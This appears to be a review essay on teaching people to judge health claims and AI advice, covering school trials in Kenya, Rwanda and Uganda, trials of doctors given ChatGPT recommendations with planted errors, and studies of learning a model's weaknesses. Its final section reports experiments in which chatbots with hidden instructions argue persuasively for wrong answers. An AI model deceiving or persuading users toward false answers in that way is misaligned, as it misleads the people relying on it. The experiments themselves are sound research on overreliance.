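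### Shorter lessons in secondary schools

In 2022, the project tried a shorter course with teenagers in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda. It had ten 40-minute lessons on nine concepts. Teachers attended a workshop of two or three days and used digital lesson plans with a projector or a blackboard, but the students had no textbooks or exercise books. Lotteries assigned half of the 244 schools to the lessons.

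Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year*, combined the results for the 8,298 students who retook the test, 73% of those in the trials. The lessons had raised the pass rate by 33 percentage points at the end of term, and the difference was still 26 points a year later. But only 53% of the taught students passed the second test, which required answering at least half of the questions correctly.

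In Uganda, 53% of taught students passed after a year, compared with 33% in the control group (Ssenyonga, Oxman and colleagues, 2025, *One-year follow-up effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention*). The results in Kenya were almost the same, at 53% and 32% (Chesire, Kaseje and colleagues, 2025, *Effects of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention on the ability*). The gap was wider in Rwanda, where 51% of taught students and 19% of the control group passed (Mugisha, Nyirazinyoye and colleagues, 2025, *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention*).

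In Kenya, students who had taken the lessons were also about 10 points more likely than the others to say they would find out the basis for a treatment claim. In Rwanda, the two groups did not differ on this, although the lessons had a larger effect on test scores there. Students can apparently remember how to judge a claim without intending to do so more often.

| Group | Teaching | Advantage in average score, at first | Advantage a year later | Share kept |
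|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary pupils, Uganda | 12 hours of lessons | 20.0 points | 16.7 points | 84% |
| Secondary students, Rwanda | About 7 hours of lessons | 20.8 points | 16.0 points | 77% |
| Secondary students, Kenya | About 7 hours of lessons | 14.1 points | 9.1 points | 65% |
| Parents, Uganda | About 1.5 hours of podcast | 15.5 points | 6.7 points | 43% |
| Teachers in the primary trial, Uganda | Two-day workshop, then teaching the lessons | 18.3 points | 17.5 points | 96% |

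The last column is a rough guide, since most of these advantages have a margin of error of three to five points.

### Healthy doubt and misplaced doubt

Children who learn that expert opinion alone is poor evidence might start to reject good advice, such as a nurse's recommendation to get a measles vaccine. This would be equivalent to relying too little on an AI, but the trials provide little evidence of how often it happened. The published results give the share of questions that children answered correctly on each concept, but don't separate their judgments of sound claims from those of unsound ones, so we cannot calculate d'.

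After a year, 45% of the primary pupils who had taken the lessons were either unable to decide whether the last treatment claim they had heard was true or very sure that it was, compared with 56% of pupils who had not taken them. Nsangi and colleagues had predicted this difference and regarded it as a benefit. But nobody checked whether the claims were true, so some of the children may have become less sure of true claims.

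The researchers also compared each child's confidence in the last claim with what the child had said it was based on. If it was based on an expert's word or someone's personal experience, only doubt counted as correct. If it was based on a study that compared treatments, doubt and confidence both counted. A child who doubted every claim could therefore have got full marks. The taught children scored about 8 points higher on this measure, but greater suspicion might explain the difference.

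Teachers and observers in the primary trial reported no harm from the lessons. In *Participants’ experiences of potential adverse effects of an intervention*, Oxman, Chesire and colleagues (2025) looked for harm in the secondary schools, using interviews, lesson observations and teachers' written comments. They found signs that some people had misunderstood the lessons, felt anxious about applying them or come into conflict with others. Such evidence can reveal problems that a multiple-choice test misses, but it can't show how common they are.

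A year after the secondary school lessons, researchers also used a questionnaire to ask about harm, but only in the schools that had taught the lessons. Without answers from the other schools, it is hard to tell which problems the lessons caused. Oxman and colleagues note that researchers who evaluate this kind of teaching generally don't look for harm.

*Development of a framework of potential adverse effects of interventions* warns that students may mistake health claims used as examples in lessons for advice, because most health lessons tell people what to do. For example, a pupil might remember that the teacher talked about ginger tea for coughs but forget that the class was supposed to question it.

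### Why some effects last longer than others

Other ways of protecting people against false claims seem to wear off sooner. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) reviews research on media-literacy training, corrections, prompts to think about accuracy, and inoculation, which exposes people to weakened examples of misleading techniques so that they recognise the techniques later. Where researchers have measured how long the effects last, including in a 2021 study by Maertens and colleagues, those effects faded within weeks or months. By contrast, Trattner notes, the Ugandan lessons and podcast still helped after a year.

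One possible reason is that the Ugandan children and parents learned general rules. A rule such as "ask what happened to people who didn't have the treatment" applies to any treatment, while a warning about one misleading technique may be of no use against another. But teaching general rules is not enough to make the effect last, because the podcast taught much the same rules as the school lessons and lost more than half of its advantage. The podcast may still have done better than a warning of the same length, but these trials didn't include one.

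Teaching time fits the results better. Among the pupils and parents, the primary pupils had the most teaching and kept the largest share of their advantage, while the parents had the least and kept the smallest share. But the primary pupils also did exercises, discussed examples and had a teacher who could correct their mistakes, whereas the parents mostly listened alone. Semakula and colleagues think practice and discussion probably mattered, which is plausible, but the trials can't separate their effects from that of the extra hours.

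The secondary school results don't settle the question either. Those students had fewer hours of lessons than the primary pupils and no exercise books, and either or both might explain why they forgot more. According to Chesire and colleagues, some Kenyan students doubted concepts that contradicted their beliefs about treatments, and some gave the lessons low priority because the material wasn't in their exams. The schools were also still catching up after closing during the pandemic.

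A year later, the teachers in the primary trial had kept almost all of their advantage over teachers in the control schools, which shows that adults can retain these skills. Age may still help explain the parents' results, since adults may find it harder to replace old habits of thought. But the teachers had attended a workshop, prepared nine lessons and explained each concept to a class, so they had used the ideas far more than the parents had. Many of the parents had only been to primary school, which may also have made a difference.

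The tests closely resembled the lessons because people from the same project designed both. This resemblance probably makes all the effects look larger than they would on an independent test. It doesn't easily explain why the children retained more than the parents, because both groups took tests based on what they had been taught. But it could explain some of the contrast with the inoculation studies, if those tested people on less familiar material.

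Trattner distinguishes between remembering a rule and noticing that a new claim calls for it. The Ugandan test mainly measured whether children remembered the rules, since they knew its purpose and each question asked them to think about a treatment. In daily life, a child has to notice unprompted that a neighbour's story about a tea is a claim that needs a comparison. The lessons seem to have helped less with noticing, since children who had taken them differed only slightly from those who had not in what they said they had done with the last claim they heard.

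Researchers could separate the effects of practice and teaching time by teaching two groups the same concepts for the same number of hours, giving only one group exercises, and testing both after a year. They could also try refresher lessons, which none of these trials included. Nsangi and colleagues doubt that a single course will change people's decisions for long, and recommend returning to the concepts in later school years and adding harder ones.

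A trial with chatbots would also have to deal with invented studies, which weren't a problem in the Ugandan test. If the girl with the cough asks a chatbot whether any study has compared children who drank ginger tea with children who didn't, it might make one up. The lessons taught children what good evidence looks like, but she would also need to read laterally to find out whether the study exists.

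## Doctors trained in AI literacy who were given wrong AI advice

Doctors know enough medicine to catch many of a chatbot's mistakes without looking anything up, so those who have also learned how chatbots go wrong should be hard to mislead. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan, tested this with colleagues from the university and local hospitals in a trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025).

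### What the doctors learned and what they saw

All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, required participants to have at least ten hours of training, including hands-on practice in prompting and evaluating content. The registration doesn't specify whether doctors practised on planted errors or found out which ones they had missed.

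Between June and August 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients. They could use their normal reference sources and, if they wished, open a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive the recommendations as ChatGPT had written them. The other 22 received versions with errors planted in three of the six cases, in random order. The researchers intended the errors to be subtle and clinically important, but detectable by a trained doctor. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

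For each patient, doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Three other doctors marked the answers without knowing which doctors had seen the AI's errors.

| | ChatGPT's own advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
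| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The second row shows a points-based score, which is not quite the same as the share of patients diagnosed correctly. Under the registered scoring rules, the best diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable alternative 9 and a wrong one 0, so a doctor who always named a reasonable alternative would score 50%.

Those 18 points also make up much of the overall score in the first row. The top diagnosis was worth 18 of 30 points, assuming doctors could earn one point for supporting evidence and one for opposing evidence on each diagnosis. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the team's April registration, gave it only 2 of about 23 points. A rough recalculation with the earlier weights shrinks the unadjusted gap between the groups from about 12 points to about 8. The later weights are defensible because patients suffer most when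 the main diagnosis is wrong, but they make the effect look larger.

The 14-point average difference understates the effect on the flawed cases, because only three of the six cases contained errors. If both groups of doctors did equally well on the other three, scores on the flawed cases dropped by about 28 points.

### Two missing comparison groups

Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. Faced with the same errors, untrained doctors might have lost more points, as many, or fewer. Training could even have made some doctors more trusting by teaching them to get good answers from ChatGPT. The trial does show that doctors are still far from immune to wrong AI advice after a 20-hour course with a unit on critical evaluation.

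To measure the effect of the course, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take it or not, then give wrong AI advice to some doctors in each group. A trial registered by Capital Medical University in China, *Improving the Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, randomises who is taught, but the lesson lasts three minutes and the participants are members of the public. They will then use ChatGPT, Gemini or sources without AI to work out what might be wrong with a patient and how urgent it is.

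The Lahore trial also had no group of doctors working without AI. The summary of a talk by Qazi (2026), *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, describes the 14-point drop as relative to "unassisted physicians", but the comparison group had ChatGPT too. The trial therefore can't separate the harm done by wrong advice from the lost benefit of right advice. Suppose a doctor would score 60% alone, 85% with right advice and 57% with wrong advice. The gap between right and wrong advice is 28 points, but wrong advice lowered the score by only 3 points compared with working alone, and the other 25 are the lost benefit of right advice.

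An earlier trial by the same team suggests that the help doctors lose when AI advice is wrong could be large. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 doctors who had taken AI training were randomly assigned to work with or without GPT-4o, and 58 finished. Doctors with the model scored 71.4% on average and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about the same time per case.

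That is almost the same as the estimated drop on the flawed cases in the later trial. Doctors who saw planted errors may therefore have done about as well as they would have without AI. The match could be a coincidence, since the trials tested different doctors and may have weighted the answers differently. *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), the registered plan for the earlier trial, gave the top diagnosis at most 2 points. Still, the 14-point figure does not show how much worse off a doctor is with a faulty chatbot than with none.

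### Did training help doctors use good advice?

The earlier trial could be read as evidence for training, because an American trial with a similar design found almost no benefit from a language model. The American trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), did not require its 50 doctors to take an AI course. Doctors with the model scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

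In Lahore, GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, and so about 40 points higher than those who didn't. Access to the model therefore closed about 70% of the gap between unaided doctors and GPT-4o alone, compared with about an eighth in the United States.

The course may have contributed to this. But without AI, the Pakistani doctors scored far lower than the American ones, so they had more reason to defer to the model. They also used a newer model. In either trial, a doctor who copied every recommendation would have scored higher than the average doctor, so closing the gap does not prove good judgement.

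According to LUMS, the doctors outperformed GPT-4o in 31% of cases. These cases tended to involve warning signs or details of the patient's situation that the model had missed.

### Medical students and false explanations

A Chinese trial did include a group working without AI, though its participants were students with no special training in checking AI answers. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 111 medical students 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The students had finished their basic courses but had not started their main hospital placements. A third of them saw correct AI explanations, a third saw false ones that often went from true premises to a wrong conclusion, and a third saw none.

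Solan (2026) reports in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy* that students got 21% right without explanations, 23% with correct ones and 9% with false ones. Correct and false explanations both raised confidence from 1.4 to 1.9 on a three-point scale. Students who read false explanations were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations did more harm than correct ones did good. The numbers support a less alarming reading. If the questions had five options, as such exam questions often do, guessing would get 20% right, so the students without AI knew almost nothing that helped them. Their mistakes look like guesses too, since a quarter of their wrong answers were the option that the false explanations promoted, as expected from guessing among four wrong options.

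In the group given false explanations, 70% of the mistakes, or about 64% of all answers, were the option the explanation supported. If these students had followed the explanation 64% of the time and otherwise picked at random among the other four options, they would have got 9% right, which matches their actual score. The correct answers they lost therefore seem to have been almost all lucky guesses.

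The 23% score with correct explanations is harder to understand, because students who follow a false explanation 64% of the time should follow a true one at least as often, and so score at least 64%. Perhaps the correct explanations discussed the medicine but pointed to an option less clearly than the false ones did. In that case, the trial compared strong hints with weak ones and can't show that false explanations are more persuasive than true ones.

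Some explanations also misled students more than others. On questions with the most persuasive explanations, 82% of students who saw them chose the promoted wrong answer, compared with 18% of students who saw no explanations. On questions with less persuasive explanations, the figures were 42% and 23%.

The editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compares this trial with a survey of 372 senior students who used AI for a year, supervised by experienced doctors. Students who engaged more with the AI later reported better AI literacy, and those who reported better AI literacy also reported stronger critical thinking. The editorial suggests that supervision might explain why the two studies' results differ. That is possible, but the students in the survey rated themselves, and such ratings have been a poor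 guide to how well people catch errors.

Medical experience seems to offer more protection. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (Columbia University Department of Biomedical Informatics, 2026) describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to family doctors, judged skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning. When the AI was wrong, the public's accuracy fell by about 21%, while the doctors' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

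This needn't contradict the Lahore result, because the comparisons differ. The doctors in the skin study did no worse than their usual standard, whereas the Lahore doctors did worse than colleagues given good advice. Experience does not fully protect doctors, however, since radiologists in a study summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?* made many more mistakes when a simulated AI misled them, even if they were very experienced.

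### Calibrated trust

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu, who study how doctors reach diagnoses, object that wrong information from a colleague misleads doctors too. The Lahore trial had no group that received the same errors from a senior doctor or a textbook. It therefore can't show that doctors are especially gullible towards machines, which is what the term "automation bias" implies. And doctors who never relied on a colleague's word would be slow and often wrong.

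Despite this objection, the errors can still do harm, because a popular chatbot can give the same wrong answer to thousands, while a mistaken colleague misleads only the few doctors who ask. But the objection does change what a course should aim for. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu want calibrated trust, which means relying on advice as far as its accuracy justifies, rather than general suspicion.

As in the Estonian trial, the high error rate makes suspicion look more useful than it would normally be. If the harm rises in proportion to the number of wrong recommendations, a chatbot that is wrong in one case out of ten would lower doctors' scores by about 3 points compared with a perfect one, instead of 14. Doctors in the earlier trial gained 27.5 points from access to GPT-4o, even with its natural mistakes. If a course had made them ignore the model, they would have lost far more points than they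 saved by avoiding those mistakes. But doctors who rarely see a mistake may stop checking for them, and each remaining error could then do more harm.

How much doctors should trust an AI also depends on the kind of case. They should be ready to overrule it when a diagnosis depends on something it tends to miss, such as a patient's living conditions. But in areas where the AI is much more accurate than doctors, overruling it will often replace a right answer with a wrong one. An essay in the medical journal JAMA, which Medical Economics reported on in August 2026, argues that doctors who correct an AI in such areas are likely to worsen its performance.

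If a doctor and an AI are both fairly reliable but make different mistakes, a disagreement between them is a useful warning, as long as the doctor has judged the case independently. If neither is reliable, their agreement means little, and the patient needs another test or a specialist.

These cases are hard to tell apart before the answer is known. The 31% of cases in which doctors beat GPT-4o could be identified only after someone had marked the answers. A doctor at work doesn't have marked answers, so they need some other sign of which recommendation to doubt.

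### A reminder and a traffic light

The Lahore team next tested whether behavioral nudges could reduce doctors' over-reliance on AI. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors saw only the advice. The rest also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light.

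The rating was the average confidence of three language models in ChatGPT's recommendation. According to Lahore University of Management Sciences' registration of the trial, the models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the three was ChatGPT's own model. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if the usual accuracy were 85%, confidence scores of 90%, 80% and 70% would average 80% and give a red light. Scores of 100%, 100% and 97% would average 99% and give an orange one.

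Doctors with the reminder and the lights scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the cases with flawed advice, scores on each of those cases rose by about 15 points. But some of the gain may have come from the cases with sound advice, if a favourable rating persuaded doctors to accept advice they would otherwise have rejected. Either change would mean that doctors got better at telling right advice from wrong.

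The reminder probably contributed less than the lights. Like the long text in Estonia, it didn't indicate which answers to doubt. It also described ChatGPT's normal accuracy, but half of the recommendations in the trial contained errors, so a high figure would have encouraged too much trust. The trial couldn't test the reminder's separate effect because no group received the reminder alone.

Another problem is that doctors may simply have followed the lights. A doctor who rejects every recommendation with a red light can avoid a planted error without reading the recommendation, but is then relying on one machine's advice instead of another's.

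Obedience can't easily explain the whole gain. A red light signals that something may be wrong but doesn't identify the patient's condition. To score well, the doctor still had to name the right diagnosis and give evidence for it, unless the flawed recommendation happened to list it as an alternative. Most likely, the doctors relied on the models to find many of the errors, then worked out many of the corrections themselves. That division of labour would be useful in a hospital, but it doesn't mean that the doctors became better at noticing errors themselves, because the lights were on throughout their single session.

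The lights may also be less useful for mistakes a chatbot makes on its own. When researchers insert an error into a recommendation, other models have a fair chance of detecting that it doesn't fit the case. But GPT-5.1 is likely to rate its own mistakes highly, and models trained on similar material may be wrong in the same way. The doctor would then see a high rating beside a wrong diagnosis.

Researchers could test whether doctors simply follow the lights by showing a red light with some correct advice and a green light with some wrong advice. Unlike doctors who follow the lights, those who check the advice would still accept some of the correct advice and reject some of the wrong advice. A final set of cases without lights would show whether the doctors had learned anything they could apply without them.

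Asking doctors to think about how much they trust an AI, without giving them any new information, seems to achieve little. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, a quasi-experiment, doctors who took a trust-calibration step were no more accurate than doctors who didn't. The doctors overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%, and the procedure included no warning that they were trusting it too much.

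A simpler change is to show the AI's recommendation only after the doctor has recorded a diagnosis. In the skin study, doctors who saw the AI's suggestion first were more likely to defer to it, especially when it came with an explanation. But this takes longer, and a doctor who has committed to a wrong diagnosis may be slower to accept the right one from the AI.

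## Learning when a particular model is wrong

A doctor who knew which kinds of case a chatbot tends to get wrong could check its answers on those cases and accept the others more readily, without needing a coloured light beside its advice. People can learn a model's weaknesses from a description, or by encountering its errors themselves and finding out afterwards that they were errors.

### Lessons on traffic lights and exam questions

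*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents software that automatically describes an AI's weaknesses. The software compares people's answers with the AI's and looks for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each group, for example, as photos of highways at night with little traffic.

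Each lesson covered one group of cases. Learners tried a case from the group while seeing the AI's answer, then found out whether they and the AI were right. Next they read the description of the group, saw how well people and the AI did on it, and learned whether to use or ignore the AI there. Finally, they repeated any lessons in which they had answered wrongly.

The researchers tried the lessons on two tasks. In one, people looked at blurred photos of roads and decided whether they contained a traffic light, with help from an image-recognition system. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, which also gave a one-sentence explanation.

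| | Traffic lights, correct | Exam questions, correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and advice on when to use it, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons significantly improved performance on the traffic lights, but the descriptions may not be the reason. Another group practised on examples with feedback but read no descriptions, and scored 80.4%, which is not significantly different from the lesson group's 82.6%.

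The lessons made no detectable difference on the exam questions, though the margin of error allows for a gain of about four percentage points. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lessons had little to add because GPT-3.5 was so much better than the participants, and because its explanations often stated that it couldn't answer. The comparison group also already knew something about the AI, since everyone had read a card showing how accurate people and the AI were, overall and on particular kinds of case.

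Telling people on each question whether to use the AI didn't help with the exam either. Accuracy was about five points lower than without this guidance, though the difference could be due to chance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested how people use advice from an AI that combines several kinds of data. Richer displays changed how often people followed the AI but not how well they told its right advice from its wrong advice. When people overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one.

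### Which weaknesses are worth teaching

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why such lessons had failed with a language model. They divide the teaching process into four stages. First, researchers choose a model and a set of questions, and separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Second, they use software to describe what the wrong answers have in common. Third, they turn the descriptions into guidelines, such as "do not use the AI for linear equations", and teach them to people. Finally, they test whether the teaching worked.

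The process can break down at any stage. The errors may have no pattern, the descriptions may be inaccurate, people may not learn them, or the test may miss what people have learned. To judge whether a pattern is worth teaching, Stringham and colleagues use two measures:

coverage = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ right answers that fit the pattern

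Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers. Sixty of the answers are about fractions, and 30 of those are wrong. The pattern "questions about fractions" has a coverage of 30% and an error ratio of 1. Someone who stopped using the model for fractions would avoid 30 wrong answers and give up 30 right ones. The remaining 940 answers would contain 70 errors, so the error rate would fall from 10% to about 7.4%.

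High coverage is not enough. The pattern "problems with several steps" might fit 500 of the answers, of which 80 are wrong. Its coverage is 80%, but its error ratio is only 0.19. Someone who rejected every answer that fit this pattern would give up more than five right answers for every wrong one they avoided.

In their analysis, the researchers counted a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model is wrong in at least a third of its attempts. They note that a lower threshold may make sense where mistakes are dangerous, as in medical diagnosis.

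Avoiding the model helps only if people have a better way to get the answer. If a pattern has an error ratio of *r*, the model is right on 1 ÷ (1 + *r*) of the questions that fit it, or two-thirds when the ratio is 0.5. People in the exam study got 53% right alone. If they did equally well on questions that fit such a pattern, those who learned it perfectly and stopped using the model for those questions would score about 14 percentage points lower on them than if they had accepted its answers. They would gain only on patterns with an error ratio above about 0.9. Lessons can therefore teach people where a model fails without improving the answers they give with its help.

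### Predicting a model's failures

Stringham and colleagues therefore tested whether people could predict when GPT-3.5 would fail, without asking them to solve the questions. For each of 20 exam questions, 20 people decided whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain. They then learned the earlier study's descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, practised applying them and judged the same questions again.

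Eighteen of the 20 did better the second time (p = 0.0009), and the effect was large (Cohen's d = 0.88). Cohen's d expresses a difference in standard deviations and is unrelated to d', the measure of discrimination. But the study had no control group, and the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers first tried recruiting online, but many people in that pilot misunderstood the task or gave nonsensical reasons.

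The scoring also favoured the second attempt. Five of each person's 20 questions fitted none of the descriptions. The expected answer to these seems to have been that no description applied, which nobody could have known before reading the descriptions. The score on these questions rose from 0% to 63%, which would by itself have raised the overall score by about 16 points if the overall score included them. The average gain was 20 points for participants without graduate training in computer science and 11 for those with it, so much of the improvement may have come from these five questions.

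On the other questions, participants' accuracy rose after the lesson from 13% to 87% for global facts and from 60% to 92% for elementary maths, but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios. Participants had been taught that the model does well on questions related to sociology, and they apparently thought this included moral scenarios, where the model often failed. Accuracy also fell from 50% to 8% for machine learning, probably because people applied a warning about quantitative calculations too broadly.

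Clearer descriptions might prevent some of these mistakes. The researchers tested various methods of describing weaknesses they already knew about, and a language model rated each description from 1 to 5. The method from the earlier study scored 3.25 at best, while showing GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common scored up to 4.5. For abstract algebra, the earlier method described the weakness as complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning, which would fit most of mathematics.

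Stringham and colleagues conclude that the teaching looks effective when people are tested on predicting the AI's failures, although it looked useless in an earlier study that tested accuracy with the AI's help. Their reasoning is sound, but they didn't measure their own participants' accuracy with the AI. The two studies also recruited different people and compared them in different ways, so the choice of test may not be the only reason their results differ.

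### Lessons that go out of date

A list of weaknesses describes only one model. Stringham and colleagues grouped 4,900 school maths problems by the skill each required, then looked for teachable patterns in several models' answers. GPT-3.5-turbo had five patterns with an error ratio of at least 0.5, and these covered 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2% of its errors. These counts exclude one skill on which accuracy was 0%, though a complete failure would be the easiest weakness to teach.

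If someone learned the five rules for GPT-3.5-turbo and then switched to GPT-4o, at least four of the rules would no longer meet the threshold. Following those rules would mean rejecting answers that were mostly right. Even someone who knew GPT-4o's one teachable weakness would have no warning about almost 90% of its errors.

Models released together also differ. Claude 3 Opus had four teachable patterns, while the smaller Claude 3 models, Sonnet and Haiku, had seven each. A school that taught pupils about one model could not assume the lesson applied to the version they used at home.

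Better models also call for rules about when to check an answer, rather than when to avoid the model. A model might be wrong on 2% of all questions but 10% of questions about probability. That is five times its overall error rate, but the error ratio (wrong answers to right ones) is still only 0.11. A student who avoided the model on probability questions would do worse unless they could get at least 90% right without it. Advising students to check its answers on probability would be better, because they could still accept the right ones.

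Experience with an old version of an AI can also mislead people. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) cites research by Bansal and colleagues in which updates to an AI disrupted users' expectations of when it would be right. The joint accuracy of users and the AI dropped sharply, then recovered as users got to know the new version. The paper warns that in health care, patients could be harmed before users adjust.

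### Learning from an adviser's track record

People who use a model regularly can learn about its current weaknesses without a lesson, but they may learn only how often it fails. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people worked on diagrams with an AI that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used the AI less. Mistakes on easy diagrams did not discourage use significantly more than mistakes on hard ones, although the researchers had expected them to.

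When errors are harder to see, people may not learn even that much. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments using questions on which people often couldn't tell whether an answer was wrong. Each question had two possible answers, and most were about physics, probability or logic. One asked whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. In a pilot test, students got 47% of the questions right, about the same as guessing.

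Participants answered 30 questions and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The adviser was usually a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer.

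Some participants received the correct answer after each conversation. The table gives the share of people who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Adviser right 4 times out of 4 | Right 2 times out of 4 | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, chatbot | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, chatbot | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, chatbot | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
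| 3, chatbot | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, chatbot | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first three experiments involved 123, 128 and 420 American students. In the fourth, 263 adults recruited online acted as decision-makers. In the first two, the last question was one the participant felt unsure about. In the third, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always wrong. Participants in the fourth were also confident, but only half of them were right.

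People who got feedback followed a chatbot with a good record much more often than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The third experiment randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so the contrast between these results doesn't come from running the experiments at different times.

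People without feedback resisted some of the false claims. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the chatbot disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. But resisting false claims didn't make them more wary in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

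Trust also started high. In the fourth experiment, 83% of people who disagreed with the chatbot in the first conversation switched to its answer, before it had any track record. They needed feedback on its failures before they trusted it less.

### What feedback did not teach

In the third experiment, all the advice in the fifth conversation was wrong. Among people whose chatbot had been right four times, 67% of those who got feedback let it talk them out of a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who didn't. A rough calculation suggests this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. People had been about 95% sure of these correct answers on average. Feedback protected people from a chatbot with a bad record, but made them more vulnerable to the first mistake by one with a good record. Across both kinds of chatbot, people followed the wrong advice about 44% of the time on average with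 feedback and 43% without.

People had good reason to trust a chatbot that had been right four times, but they couldn't tell from its record which answer to doubt. In the first experiment, people who got feedback switched to the chatbot's answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, so they didn't measurably distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Feedback and bonuses did help people tell the two apart in Shaw and Nave's experiment, where the chatbot gave both right and wrong advice and people could work out the answers themselves.

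Knowing the answer gave people some protection against a chatbot's errors. Across the experiments, people who were initially right and 50% confident had an estimated 82% chance of switching to the chatbot's wrong answer, compared with 60% for those who were 90% confident. Confidence made less difference among people who were initially wrong. But 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so feeling sure of an answer isn't enough reason to stand by it.

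Participants were also poor at judging why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, those whose chatbot was never right in the first four conversations rated honest mistakes and instructions to mislead as about equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, on average). A user who mistakes deliberate deception for honest error may look only for gaps in the model's knowledge and miss the subjects on which it has a reason to mislead.

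### Human advisers and flattery

In the last experiment, some advisers were other participants told to argue for an assigned answer. Over all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them, people ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was a chatbot and 65% of the time when it was a human. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those talking to the chatbot recognised it as an AI.

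A good record helped the chatbot far more than it helped the human advisers. Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers often lacked the knowledge to explain even a right answer convincingly. When arguing for a right answer, the advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the chatbot. The chatbot's messages were also about four times as long.

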